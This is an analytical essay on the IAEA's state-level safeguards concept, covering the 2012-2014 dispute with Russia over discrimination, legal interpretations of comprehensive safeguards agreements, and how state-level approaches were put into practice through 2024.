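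Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) question whether the technical factors are as objective as their supporters suggest, and propose four changes to the process:

- put the test of technical plausibility on a sounder basis;
- treat the intrinsic difficulty of each step in a formal way;
- assess the uncertainty in the information that analysts collect;
- issue guidance on factors that the list of six omits but that may affect how long a path takes.

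The uncertainty proposal is the easiest to apply to the two-country example. If analysts give the reprocessing plant in Country B a range of three to six years instead of a single figure, the path takes between 4.7 and 6.5 years. Because part of that range is within the five-year limit, a cautious analyst would keep the path in the plan, perhaps with a low priority. This approach would create extra work, since wide ranges would add marginal paths to many countries' plans.

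An estimate of how fast a project could move may be badly wrong if it ignores money, urgency and the quality of management. But urgency depends on what a government wants, which the IAEA has promised not to judge. The agency could assume a crash programme in every state, as the Criteria in effect did. That would treat states alike but give up some of the savings expected from tailoring.

Cooley and Moran find a similar limit in the three factors they examine most closely: the accounting system, cooperation and the IAEA's experience. They considered numerical measures and concluded that the general characteristics of a state "cannot be meaningfully quantified". Some parts of a factor can still be checked. One possible check is whether an authority acknowledges a question from the IAEA within a month and says when it will answer.

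They list thirteen conditions for cooperation on access, such as whether inspectors can travel without delay and take their equipment out of the country. They would mark each practice on a four-step scale, from one that other states should copy to one that makes safeguards less effective. They would use another scale to choose a response for each area of cooperation, from nothing to training or other help. They also propose a worksheet on the IAEA's experience in a state, with questions such as whether unannounced inspections are workable there. If the answer is no, the next question is which other measure could meet the same objective.

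They reject a total score for each state. The weights would have to reflect each country's fuel cycle, and culture and politics would influence how they were chosen. A ranking of states would immediately start an argument, and it would not help inspectors decide what to do differently. In 2013 the IAEA likewise told its Board that it did not use the factors to rate or grade states.

Separate marks are easier to challenge, because a government can see which practice is in question and produce its records. The marks still depend on judgement. If a state takes six weeks to issue an inspector's visa, one analyst may decide that the delay only wastes time, and another that it gives the state a chance to hide something. They would give different marks, which could lead to different numbers of inspections.

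## The dispute over discrimination, 2012 to 2014

In June 2012 Russia surprised the Board of Governors by attacking the state-level concept (SLC), a term the Secretariat had used in its annual safeguards reports since 2004. Over the following months, Russian diplomats objected that IAEA officials could decide how heavily to inspect a country based on their own opinions and other governments' intelligence. The argument lasted more than two years, and the Secretariat responded to it in the Director General's reports of 2013 and 2014.

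### How the dispute arose

Mayhew found no serious challenge to the SLC, to integrated safeguards or to any country's plan before the Board's June 2012 meeting, the session that normally deals with the annual safeguards report. The report for 2011 described state-specific factors and state evaluation groups in more detail than earlier ones had, and some governments thought these were new. Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, may have contributed to that impression by telling a 2010 symposium that the IAEA needed to develop its approach further. Many missions in Vienna give one diplomat several subjects and rotate their staff, so few delegates knew the long technical reports in which the Secretariat had described its work.

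Some governments were also uneasy about the use of intelligence. In June 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its agreement, largely on information from the United States. That November the Director General reported on possible weapons work in Iran, again drawing on information from other states. The Secretariat had been calling its method "information-driven", a term its advisers had chosen because they feared that "risk-informed" would suggest subjective judgement. A few states took it to mean that intelligence would steer inspections, and the Secretariat dropped the term after 2011.

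At the General Conference in September 2012, the Russian delegation accused the Secretariat of carrying out the Conference's resolutions selectively and of deciding on safeguards approaches "behind closed doors". The Conference asked the Director General to report to the Board on the "conceptualization and development" of the state-level concept. Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Union had already defended the concept at that month's Board meeting, according to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (2012) by Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute.

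### Two reports and six meetings

Yukiya Amano, the Director General, submitted the first report in August 2013. The Board's debate in September took three sittings and fills 262 paragraphs of the official record. Attendees told Mayhew that senior officials gave contradictory answers when delegates asked whether integrated safeguards and the SLC were the same thing. Some delegations also believed that the Secretariat had consulted other governments but not theirs.

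The Board took note of the report and of Amano's promise to supply more information. The General Conference's resolution of 20 September noted that he would produce a supplementary document "for consideration and action" by the Board before the next year's Conference. It also stressed that safeguards should remain non-discriminatory and distinguished a state's obligations from the measures it accepts voluntarily. According to Mayhew, both provisions were new in the Conference's yearly resolution on safeguards.

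In November the Secretariat sorted the questions into eight themes and invited comments from all members. It received 18 written replies, including one from the European Union. Tero Varjoranta, who had succeeded Nackaerts in October, then led six technical meetings. The speaker figures come from the IAEA's 2014 document, which gives none for the opening meeting.

| Meeting in 2014 | Subject | Delegations that spoke |
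|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Questions so far and plan for the talks | No figure |
| 25 February | Scope of the concept, objectives | 23 |
| 19 March | Verification effort, state-specific factors | 20 |
| 15 April | Sources of information, information security | 9 |
| 30 May | Legal framework, performance, consultations, conclusions | 16 |
| 2 July | Outline of the supplementary document | 16 |

The meeting on information drew the fewest speakers, although Russia pressed that subject hardest. Either other governments cared less about it, or they preferred not to discuss intelligence in front of some 90 colleagues. The Secretariat also held 17 bilateral meetings, where states could ask about their own cases in confidence. It had planned to finish the document for the Board's June meeting but took until August to allow more consultation.

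Mayhew reports that the Board and some of the loudest critics received the new document well in September 2014. The Board took note of it, a step that one delegation welcomed in a United Nations General Assembly debate. That year's General Conference resolution stated that the SLC "does not, and will not" bring additional rights or obligations, and that it does not change the interpretation of existing ones.

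### Whether taking note means approval

Mayhew explains that when the IAEA Board "takes note" of a document, it is usually understood to have approved it. The Board's earlier decisions show how broadly the phrase can apply.

| Year | Subject | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Programme 93+2, Part I | Took note of the Director General's plan to carry out the measures and urged states to cooperate |
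| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol | Approved the text |
| 2002 | Framework for integrated safeguards | Took note of it and asked the Director General to proceed |
| 2013 | First report on the SLC | Took note of the report and of the promise of another |
| 2014 | Supplementary document | Took note |

The decisions of 1995 and 2002 support Mayhew's reading, because the Secretariat went ahead both times and nobody treated the step as unauthorised. But in 2002 the Board also asked the Director General to proceed, whereas in 2014 the Secretariat recommended only that the Board take note of the "clarifications and additional information" and of the Director General's intention to keep it informed. The Board let the work continue without explicitly endorsing the SLC. Whether that was enough depends on whether the Director General already had the authority to make the change.

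### Russia's demand for a mandate

Russia told the General Conference in September 2012 that the Board, not the Secretariat, should decide the future of safeguards and approve the state-level approach. That December, Hibbs wrote that no other state seemed to take this position.

The Secretariat answered that when the Board approves a safeguards agreement, it authorises the Director General to carry it out. He then reports to the Board, mainly through the annual safeguards report. Under this view, the Board has to act only when the IAEA needs new powers, as it did when it approved the Additional Protocol (AP).

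This answer is good for how often inspectors visit a particular plant, because the Secretariat has always decided that within the limits of each agreement. It is weaker for a new method that will eventually apply to every state. The Secretariat took the framework for integrated safeguards to the Board in 2002, before applying it widely, and had less reason to skip that step for a broader change. Mayhew thinks a technical change does not need the Board's approval, but he also faults the Secretariat for not keeping governments informed.

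### Intelligence from other governments

Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, put his country's case to an IAEA symposium in October 2014 (*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He accepted that the safeguards system, which he called a "living organism", has to change to survive. But he complained that governments seemed expected to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information" (quoted in Mayhew). He also feared that the Secretariat could become a "supranational structure" for collecting and analysing intelligence.

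The Secretariat had replied to this concern in August, promising to use no new types of information. It explained that information from third parties was a very small part of what it received, and that some had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility. Analysts compare such information with other evidence before acting on it, and the first step is always to ask the state concerned. The IAEA's Statute also forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

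The IAEA's record gives some support to this reply. In 2003 it found that documents behind American claims about Iraq were "not authentic". According to Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, in the early 1990s Russia also gave the agency information about South Africa's weapons work. In 2002 it supplied information that supported the IAEA's doubts about claims that Iraq had restarted its programme.

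These checks can catch false information, but selective information is harder to correct. Suppose two countries each have four undeclared activities, and foreign governments tell the IAEA about three in the first country and none in the second. The IAEA investigates and confirms all three in the first country but opens no investigation in the second. It can look for the missing cases in satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, but it cannot know what governments have withheld. The problem remains even though third-party information is a small share of the total, because one accurate tip can start an investigation.

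### Judgements about cooperation

In September 2012 Russia asked for a list of the state-specific factors, fearing that their use would be subjective. Several other states thought cooperation in particular was hard to measure, and that officials could use it to judge a government's nuclear intentions.

The Secretariat answered that its list of six factors was closed and excluded political considerations, and repeated that path analysis does not judge intentions. It judged cooperation only by conduct that agreements cover, such as punctual reports and visas. Mayhew considers this answer sufficient because dates on letters and visa applications show whether a state was late.

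Dates can show that a report came three weeks late, but not how many extra inspections should follow. The IAEA lists the factors officials may consider but lets them decide how much weight to give each one. An outside critic could therefore prove that an official had used a forbidden factor, but would find it much harder to prove that an official had given a permitted factor too much weight.

Voluntary measures also raise a difficulty. Mayhew's examples of the IAEA's experience in a state include a history of going beyond safeguards requirements to improve transparency. If two states meet every obligation, but the IAEA inspects one less because it also offers extra data, the other receives more inspections for doing only what it had promised. That is a reasonable way to save inspectors' time, but it weakens the distinction between obligations and voluntary measures that the General Conference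 drew in 2013.

### Equal treatment under the same agreement

Hibbs heard in late 2012 that Russia was complaining of double standards between states with the same kind of agreement, citing mainly the IAEA's treatment of South Korea and Iran. A related worry was that lighter inspections for some states would mean heavier ones for others.

The Secretariat pointed to its common procedures and committee reviews and wrote that the aim was "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another".

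Whether the IAEA kept that last promise depends on whether one counts inspection days or shares of the total. Suppose it spends 50 inspection days on each of two groups and then saves 10 days in the first. If it does not use the saved days, the second group's share of the total rises from 50% to about 56%, although inspectors visit it no more often than before. If it spends them on the second group, it has shifted effort. The IAEA had another use for the savings, because the amount of material under safeguards had grown by 14% in five years and its budget had not kept pace. A government can test the promise by counting inspection days on its own territory from year to year, but its share of the IAEA's total is weak evidence.

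### States without an Additional Protocol

According to Hibbs, Russia and others argued that the IAEA might give up on persuading every state to conclude an Additional Protocol (AP) and instead use the state-level concept (SLC) to gain access that states had not accepted voluntarily. Mayhew also reports that some states saw the SLC as a "back door" to AP measures.

The Secretariat answered that the SLC does not replace an AP. It said that a state without an AP would have no new duty to provide information or access, and that activities based on the Safeguards Criteria would remain the main way to check the state's declared plants. This also answered states that had asked Hibbs's sources what would happen to the Criteria.

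The reply covers legal duties, but a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement can still come under pressure. The IAEA may ask about published research that the state had no duty to declare, and the question remains unresolved if the state declines to answer. The prospect of lighter inspections also gives the state a reason to conclude an additional protocol. Both pressures existed before 2012, so the state-level concept did not create them, though a written plan for each state might make them more systematic.

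### Other states' reasons

Hibbs and Mayhew name Russia and describe the other critics mostly by their concerns. The list of governments that sent written comments does not show who objected either, because it includes the United States and Japan as well as Brazil, Cuba, Iran and South Africa. Jodi Lieberman (2012), an American non-proliferation specialist, mentions opposition from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. She thinks many governments resent safeguards as an obstacle to nuclear trade and have little interest in stronger ones because they have no sizable nuclear programmes.

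Mayhew reports a more specific objection from some developing countries, which opposed the factor that measures the technical capabilities of a state's accounting system because poorer countries are the least likely to have an advanced one. One state was about to come under integrated safeguards and feared losing both the lighter inspections and the broader conclusion if it was assessed poorly. Mayhew replies that none of the factors is a minimum requirement, and that the IAEA has sent missions to help national authorities since 2004. He concedes that a state could in theory lose the conclusion for a year if its accounting were weak and the IAEA lacked the staff to make up for it.

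According to Hibbs, when the IAEA discussed applying the SLC to states with item-specific agreements, one of these states denied that this would happen. The 2014 document included these states, but only for the items listed in their agreements. Iran's objection was about legal authority. In its own dispute with the IAEA, it had long argued that inspectors could not demand proof that it had no undeclared activities unless Iran had an AP in force.

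### Hibbs on Russia's motives

Most of the people Hibbs questioned in Vienna thought that Russia's real quarrel was with the United States. They pointed to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the conflicts in Libya and Syria, and the possibility that IAEA findings on Iran would be used to justify an American attack. Hibbs could not check this with the Russian government, which from September 2012 declined to discuss the subject with him.

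Two years later Hibbs also pointed to President Putin's speech of July 2012, in which he told Russia's ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously. Hibbs noted too that former employees of American laboratories and agencies had held senior posts in safeguards development, which fitted a Russian story of Western dominance after the Cold War. The speech cannot explain Russia's first attack on the SLC, which came in June.

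Hibbs wrote that Russia's questions at the 2014 symposium were good ones that the IAEA had to answer, and that participants found its contributions to technical meetings constructive. A speaker from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, also gave a paper at the symposium. In the abstract, which appears in *The IAEA Safeguards System in the XXI Century*, Kozlova announced a technical assessment of the SLC's strengths and weaknesses. Russia could have had political motives and still asked sound questions, and the Secretariat has to give sound answers whatever the motives were.

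### The legal argument

Some governments used the debate to reopen the question of whether the IAEA may look for undeclared material in a CSA state. In her September 2014 paper *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood called this the most disconcerting part of the dispute. She had headed the safeguards section of the IAEA's legal office for many years. Like Mayhew, she held that a CSA gives the IAEA authority to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. She feared that governments' arguments over the SLC would damage measures the IAEA had used since the early 1990s.

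Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, answered her in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014). He praised her analysis as more careful than much other writing on safeguards law, but he reads CSAs more narrowly. He has argued that a state's duty to declare everything does not give the IAEA a general power to investigate whether the state has done so. When he reposted Berdennikov's speech as *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, he recommended its passages on intelligence and completeness and hoped that Rockwood was listening.

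Both positions start from paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, the model for CSAs. The paragraph gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, in accordance with the terms of the agreement. Rockwood's case is stronger if "all" defines the IAEA's task, but the detailed terms deal mainly with declared plants, so reading the task from them favors Joyner.

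The Board's practice supports Rockwood's position. The IAEA's 2014 document cites eight decisions from 1990 to 2011 in which the Board asked a state to declare everything, or asked the Director General to verify that it had. A critic can reply that the Board cannot expand its powers by using them repeatedly. But on the narrow reading, Iraq's agreement would have given inspectors almost no reason to look beyond the plants Iraq chose to declare. Joyner's argument is stronger on the means of investigation, where the model agreement's procedures are limited.

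Neither position settles how far inspections may differ between two CSA states. On that question, the Secretariat relied mainly on the grounds in paragraph 81 of the model agreement, which include the fuel cycle and the accounting system but not visas or access for inspectors. To take visas and access into account, it cited paragraph 3, which requires the state and the IAEA to cooperate but does not link cooperation to the number of inspections. The Secretariat's use of cooperation is defensible because the list in paragraph 81 is open-ended, but it has less support in the text than the technical factors.

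### Testing the charge of discrimination

The word "discrimination" covered several complaints in this debate. One was that the IAEA has different rules for states with the same agreement, though on paper it does not. The large difference in rules, between nuclear-weapon states and the rest, comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and predates the SLC. Hibbs even heard that Russia had no objection to applying the SLC on its own territory. But each state-level approach is an internal document, so a government cannot compare its own with its neighbour's to see whether the Secretariat followed the same rules in both.

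Another complaint is that the IAEA inspects some states less than others under the same rules, but the system is designed to do this. Showing bias would require evidence that the differences follow politics more closely than the six factors. The list of 53 states under integrated safeguards in 2014 does not suggest political bias. It included Cuba, which was under an American embargo, and Armenia, a military ally of Russia, and both had met the same conditions as Germany and Japan. This is only a rough check, because membership of the group does not show how much each state's inspections fell. Comparing inspection days in pairs of states with similar plants and records would be a better check, but the IAEA does not publish enough detail about individual countries.

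The remaining complaint is that governments respond differently to similar breaches, and here Russia had its best example.

### South Korea and Iran

In August 2004, after its AP had entered into force, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors had already been asking about some of its past nuclear work. Hibbs dates the Board's lenient response to 2005, but the Board dealt with the case in November 2004.

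| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| How the work came to light | Government disclosure in 2004 | An exiled opposition group named two sites in 2002; inspectors found more in 2003 |
| Undeclared work | Laser enrichment of about 0.2 g of uranium, to 77% at the peak; less than a gram of plutonium; uranium conversion | Imported uranium, enrichment with centrifuges and lasers, plutonium separation, conversion |
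| Period | Separate experiments between the early 1980s and 2000 | A programme of about 18 years |
| First response by the Board | Chair's summary expressing serious concern, November 2004 | Chair's summary, June 2003; critical resolutions from September 2003 |
| Finding of non-compliance | None | September 2005 |
| Report to the Security Council | None | Board request in February 2006 |

South Korea's laser product averaged about 10% uranium-235, so it contained about 0.02 g of the isotope, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The Board took no further action, citing the small amounts, South Korea's cooperation, and the absence of any sign that the work had continued.

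The small amounts in South Korea's case do not alone explain the difference, because Iran's undeclared experiments had also produced far less plutonium and enriched uranium than a bomb would need, and the uranium was enriched to a much lower level. More importantly, Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant at Natanz and had given inspectors false accounts for years. These are good reasons for a more severe response to Iran, but weaker reasons for finding only Iran in non-compliance, because both states had failed to declare material and the IAEA's Statute sets no minimum quantity for a breach. Hibbs reports that some Western experts agreed with Russia on the principle, though many thought South Korea's conduct trivial beside Iran's record of deception.

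Libya's case also makes cooperation a less convincing explanation for why the Board did not find South Korea non-compliant. In March 2004 the Board found Libya non-compliant even though it had voluntarily disclosed its secret weapons programme and was helping inspectors dismantle it, and asked the Director General to report the matter to the Security Council for information only. The Board could have done the same with South Korea, recording the breach and praising the disclosure. Libya's programme was much more serious because it aimed at a weapon, but the decision shows that a formal finding did not have to lead to punishment.

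Politics also shaped Iran's case, at first to its advantage. The Director General reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, but the Board waited 27 months before finding it non-compliant. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension of Iran's enrichment work. The Board made its finding only after Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005. Resuming conversion did not itself breach Iran's safeguards agreement, so the timing reflected the collapse of the diplomatic deal more than any new discovery by inspectors.

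The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, including Russia's. Russia voted with the majority the following February, when the Board asked the Director General to report Iran to the Security Council. Governments on the Board made both decisions. The Secretariat supplied the facts, but its plans for choosing inspections played no part in the votes. Hibbs likewise notes that the South Korean case has no direct connection with state-level planning.

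The case therefore weakens Russia's demand that the Board take control of the SLC. The clearest example of unequal treatment Russia could offer came from the Board itself, where members vote on instructions from their governments. If the Board approved each state's inspection plan, the same alliances and rivalries would enter decisions that IAEA staff now make under written procedures. Russia had a stronger argument for asking the Secretariat to explain those procedures in detail, and the 2014 consultations partly provided that explanation.

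## State-level approaches in practice, 2015 to 2024

In 2014 only 53 states had a state-level safeguards approach (SLA), and the Secretariat planned to write one for every other state with a safeguards agreement. By 2024, 135 of the 182 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) had an SLA, and the Secretariat had rewritten its drafting procedure so that its country teams would work more consistently.

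### How far the plans spread

The Secretariat first updated the 53 existing SLAs, finishing in 2016, according to the IAEA annual report quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018). That year it also wrote SLAs for eight more states with the broader conclusion and for two with an Additional Protocol (AP) but no broader conclusion. The table shows how the number of SLAs grew. Its figures for 2018 and 2024 come from those years' editions of the IAEA Director General's yearly report to the General Conference, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, and those for 2019 come from Bytchkov and Cooley.

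| States with an SLA | 2014 | June 2018 | End of 2019 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, AP and broader conclusion | 53 | 67 | 67 | 71 |
| CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | 0 | 34 | 37 | 39 |
| CSA only | 0 | 29 | 27 | 25 |
| All CSA states | 53 | 130 | 131 | 135 |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Secretariat developed state-level approaches for 77 more states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in about three and a half years, then for only five more in the next six years. The total was 133 at the end of 2022, according to the IAEA.

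The states that received SLAs after the original 53 added very little nuclear material. In 2014 the original 53 held 75% of all safeguarded material and CSA states together held about 79%, so the 53 accounted for some 95% of the CSA total. The IAEA (2019) reported that states with SLAs held 97% of the safeguarded material in CSA states, and the share was still 97% in 2024. Of the 135 states with SLAs in 2024, 69 had a small quantities protocol, which means they had little or no nuclear material to inspect.

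Among states with only a CSA, all 25 that had SLAs by June 2024 also had a small quantities protocol. They therefore cannot have included Brazil, Argentina or Iran, which have substantial nuclear programmes and no AP in force. In 2012 some governments had feared that the state-level concept would be used to introduce AP measures in such countries without their agreement to an AP. Practice up to 2024 did not show whether this fear was justified, because the Secretariat had not yet written SLAs for these countries.

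### The 2018 report on lessons learned

In 2016 and 2017 the General Conference asked for an account of how the updated state-level approaches were working. The Secretariat gave states its first impressions at an informal briefing in November 2017 and more detail at a technical meeting in April 2018. In July 2018 the Director General sent the Board *Implementation of State-Level Safeguards Approaches for States under Integrated Safeguards* (GOV/2018/20), which covered "experience gained and lessons learned".

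The public reports that mention GOV/2018/20 do not give its findings. The IAEA's 2018 report to the General Conference announced it in one sentence and gave no figure for inspection days saved. Two years later, Bytchkov and Cooley cited GOV/2018/20 but still wrote that nobody had independently assessed whether the SLAs were effective or efficient. They also asked the Secretariat to compare the existing SLAs to check that their objectives and measures were consistent, which suggests that GOV/2018/20 had not settled the matter.

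The Secretariat's next steps show more clearly that inconsistency was the problem it took most seriously. In 2019 it started a project to make path analysis and the drafting of state-level approaches more consistent. In *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*, Renis and Massimo Aparo, then head of the safeguards department, wrote that the IAEA was making its procedures more uniform "to ensure consistency and non-discrimination".

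The inconsistency came from the freedom each state evaluation group had in judging a country's technical abilities. Two unbiased groups could plan different inspections for similar states if their estimates of how long it would take to build a hidden reprocessing plant differed by a year.

### A standard procedure

The project ended in 2023, and in 2024 the Secretariat finalised the new procedure for states with the broader conclusion. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the changes.

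| Decision | Earlier practice | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| How long a hidden plant would take | Each group's judgement | A model plant with standard processing times, and a common list of the industry, equipment and knowledge needed |
| How long a path is | Plausible if five years or less | Near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five) or long term (five or more) |
| How closely to cover a path | Each group ranked its objectives | Coverage goals set for the whole department |
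| How likely inspectors should be to detect a step | No common technical procedure | Performance targets set under common instructions |

Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define the model plant. They included specialists from Russia, the main critic of the state-level concept, and from Brazil, which has declined an Additional Protocol.

A coverage goal applies to a whole path. Shorter paths, and those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing, get higher goals. The Secretariat then sets a performance target for each step on the path so that the targets together meet the goal. The state evaluation group chooses inspections and other measures to meet those targets. Senior managers and a departmental committee review the state-level approach, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it.

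The 2025 report gives no numbers for the goals, but an invented example shows how the chances of detection at each step combine. Suppose the goal for a path is an 80% chance of detection, and the path has two steps at declared plants and two hidden steps. Suppose also that the Secretariat assumes a 20% chance of finding each hidden step, and that all the chances are independent. The state would then escape both searches 64% of the time. To keep its overall chance of escape at 20%, its chance of going undetected at both declared plants must be no more than 0.20 / 0.64, or 31%. A detection chance of about 44% at each plant is enough.

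If the Secretariat instead assumes each search has a 40% chance of success, the target at each declared plant falls to about 25%. The sampling formula for spent fuel would then require an inspector at a pond of 200 assemblies, two of which hold a significant quantity, to check about 27 of them instead of 50. The number of measurements would therefore depend on a guess about how effective the work in Vienna is. Common instructions make that guess consistent between teams but not more accurate.

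The IAEA's targets for detecting undeclared steps are also less exact than those for declared plants. The Secretariat pursues them through complementary access and information analysis, and reassesses a state's enrichment, reactor and reprocessing capabilities at set intervals. A target can therefore be a schedule for reassessment, which is easy to meet but hard to convert into a probability of detection.

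On paper, the three length categories replace a sharp five-year limit with a gradual one, because longer paths now have their own category. The IAEA promises "sufficient coverage" of paths outside the most sensitive group, but its 2025 report does not specify how much verification a long-term path receives.

By June 2025 the Secretariat had written or updated 45 SLAs under the new method, up from 30 a year earlier. It was still adapting the method for CSA states without the broader conclusion, and had not yet considered whether to use it for nuclear-weapon states and states with item-specific agreements.

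### Inspection days and credit for savings

The amount of material under safeguards grew by 24% between 2010 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That is about 2.7% a year, the same rate as the 14% growth over five years that the IAEA reported in 2014. If field days had stayed level over the eight years, field days per unit of material would have fallen by 19%.

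A fall in inspection effort per tonne of nuclear material would not prove that the SLC had saved any effort. Much of the new material is spent fuel from reactors already under safeguards. It is stored in the same ponds and dry stores as older fuel, so inspectors do not need a new trip for each extra tonne. The IAEA has also replaced some field visits with equipment. At the end of 2013, 22 states had systems that sent readings to the IAEA between inspections, and by 2022 there were 32.

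Some labour-saving methods also spread to countries without the broader conclusion. In the year to June 2018, the IAEA developed or improved a short-notice random inspection scheme for a conversion plant in Argentina. It was also finalising a way to verify spent fuel going into dry storage in Mexico with fewer inspectors present, and had developed a similar method for Pakistan. Pakistan has only item-specific agreements and had no state-level approach, so any inspection days saved there cannot come from one.

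Other events raised the total. The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA additional work in Iran from January 2016. In 2021, quarantine rules during the COVID-19 pandemic added 2,136 days to inspectors' time in the field, over 14% of the year's total, which implies a total of roughly 15,000. Comparing 2021 with 2014 would therefore mostly reflect the pandemic's effect. The count also excludes analysts' work in Vienna, so it would not show growth in path analysis and state evaluation.

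The best test of the state-level concept would compare the same states before and after their state-level approaches changed. The IAEA's 2025 report makes a limited comparison of this kind for the revised procedure. In almost all the states concerned, the expected average number of field activities a year stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The IAEA calls the overall effect "very limited". The changes it reports are mostly to where inspectors concentrate their work within a country.

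The Secretariat has a reason to want that outcome, because it had to carry out the new procedure within its existing resources. Its instructions for setting targets take account of the cost of each measure, so effort is partly an input to the method. In 2013 the IAEA expected SLAs to reduce field effort below the level in the original integrated-safeguards plans. The 2025 findings do not support large further savings from the latest refinement. The firmer evidence of savings still comes from the older comparison of Australian and Japanese sites before and after integrated safeguards, which used fixed rules for relaxing the Criteria and little path analysis.

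### What Russian and American experts agreed on

While the Secretariat worked on its procedure, the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS) in Moscow and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington tried to narrow the disagreement between Russia and the United States. They brought together former diplomats, former IAEA officials and academics, who met twice in 2019 and held five online sessions in 2020. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) contains the four resulting papers, one of them by Bytchkov and Cooley. The participants spoke for themselves, although officials from both governments observed some meetings.

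Grigory Berdennikov, who had presented Russia's objections at the IAEA symposium in 2014, wrote a paper on safeguards principles with John Carlson, a former Australian safeguards official, Thomas Countryman, a former American diplomat, and Anton Khlopkov of CENESS. The four accepted that the type and intensity of inspections would differ between states based on objective factors. They considered safeguards non-discriminatory if common criteria governed that intensity and the general objectives were the same for states with similar agreements. They ruled out political considerations and judgements about a state's presumed intentions.

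The paper also drops Russia's most far-reaching demand, made in 2012, that the Board approve the state-level approach. The paper asks the Secretariat only to report to the Board on its methods and any change in the state-specific factors, and to defend its use of information in open discussion.

Views on the law also shifted. In a joint paper, Mark Hibbs, Laura Rockwood and two Russian specialists, Vladimir Kuchinov and Alexander Tuzov, wrote that the IAEA's concentration on declared material before 1991 was "a matter of practice and not a matter of law", which had been Rockwood's position in the 2014 dispute. Berdennikov and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that the lack of an AP does not prevent the Secretariat from assessing indications of undeclared work and asking the state to explain. This wording supports following up on a lead, but it is less clear about searching without one.

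The arguments often did not follow nationality, as Khlopkov and his American co-chair, Corey Hinderstein of NTI, had expected them to. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA tended to agree with one another and sometimes disagreed with former government officials. The chairs did not list national differences. The remaining disputes were about how far to trust the Secretariat's judgement and how to check it.

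The paper on principles called for a complete list of state-specific factors, although the Secretariat had given the Board a closed list of six in 2014, six years earlier. The 2014 document had evidently not satisfied at least some of the paper's authors. The paper also called for the Secretariat to address all technically feasible paths in a state. The IAEA's method allows a yearly plan to leave some objectives for another year, so it meets this demand only if "address" covers a cycle of several years.

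Participants also proposed different remedies. Several wanted the IAEA to bring back the Safeguards Technical Report, a classified document that had given governments more detail than the annual safeguards report. Others suggested giving the IAEA's advisory groups a bigger role or creating a "safeguards auditor". The group broadly supported measurable targets for how often and how intensively inspectors work in a state, and the chairs urged both governments to support the Secretariat's project. The agreement bound neither government, and the participants had come because they were willing to look for common ground, so it is weak evidence of what Russian or American officials would accept.

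### Whether like states are treated alike

The revised procedure makes equal treatment more likely. The IAEA now applies the same assumed times for a hidden plant and the same coverage goals to states with the same industry and the same safeguards agreement. This guards against bias better than asking each team to be fair, because a team that wants to inspect a country more heavily has to change a recorded assumption and justify the change to a committee.

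The 2025 figures on field activities also give some indirect evidence about the earlier SLAs. If teams had been treating similar states very differently, a common standard should have produced large increases in some countries and large cuts in others, but the IAEA reports mostly small changes. The old differences may have been modest, or the Secretariat may have set the new targets to keep the workload nearly the same. In the second case, the figures are weak evidence about past fairness. The IAEA has not published enough to tell which explanation is right.

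The equal treatment is also incomplete. By mid-2025 the Secretariat had used the new method for 45 states, while 75 had received the broader conclusion, the IAEA's most favourable finding, for 2024. For some years, therefore, one state may have an SLA based on standard times while a similar state has one based on an earlier team's estimate. The evidence also comes from states that already had the broader conclusion. States without it have more reason to worry about bias, and the Secretariat was still working out how to apply the method to them.

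The IAEA reports that the new procedure gives "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results". A strong test would be to have two teams work separately from the same country's file, then compare the state-level approaches they produce. The 2025 report mentions no such trial. Shared software will give the same answer from the same inputs, but the teams still have to judge what a country's industry can do.

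### Whether an outsider could check

Operators could largely predict inspections under the Safeguards Criteria, but a state-level approach (SLA) provides no comparable public standard. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, nobody outside the Secretariat can see an SLA, including the state it covers.

A state sees the inspections on its own territory, but not the coverage goals or estimated path lengths behind them. The Secretariat held informal consultations on the revised procedure with 25 members of the Board and other interested states, but explaining the method does not verify how staff applied it to a particular country.

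Bytchkov and Cooley made four recommendations in 2020. For states with the broader conclusion, the Secretariat has largely met two of them, which called for standard ways to assess a state's abilities and a procedure for performance targets. To increase openness, they also recommended a briefing or report on the new template for state evaluation reports, and state-by-state reporting on how well the Secretariat had met its objectives. According to their account in *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level*, which draws on Aparo and Renis (2019), the template requires each team to record how it used the state-specific factors and whether the planned measures worked. The revised procedure improves the Secretariat's internal records but does not give other governments access to them.

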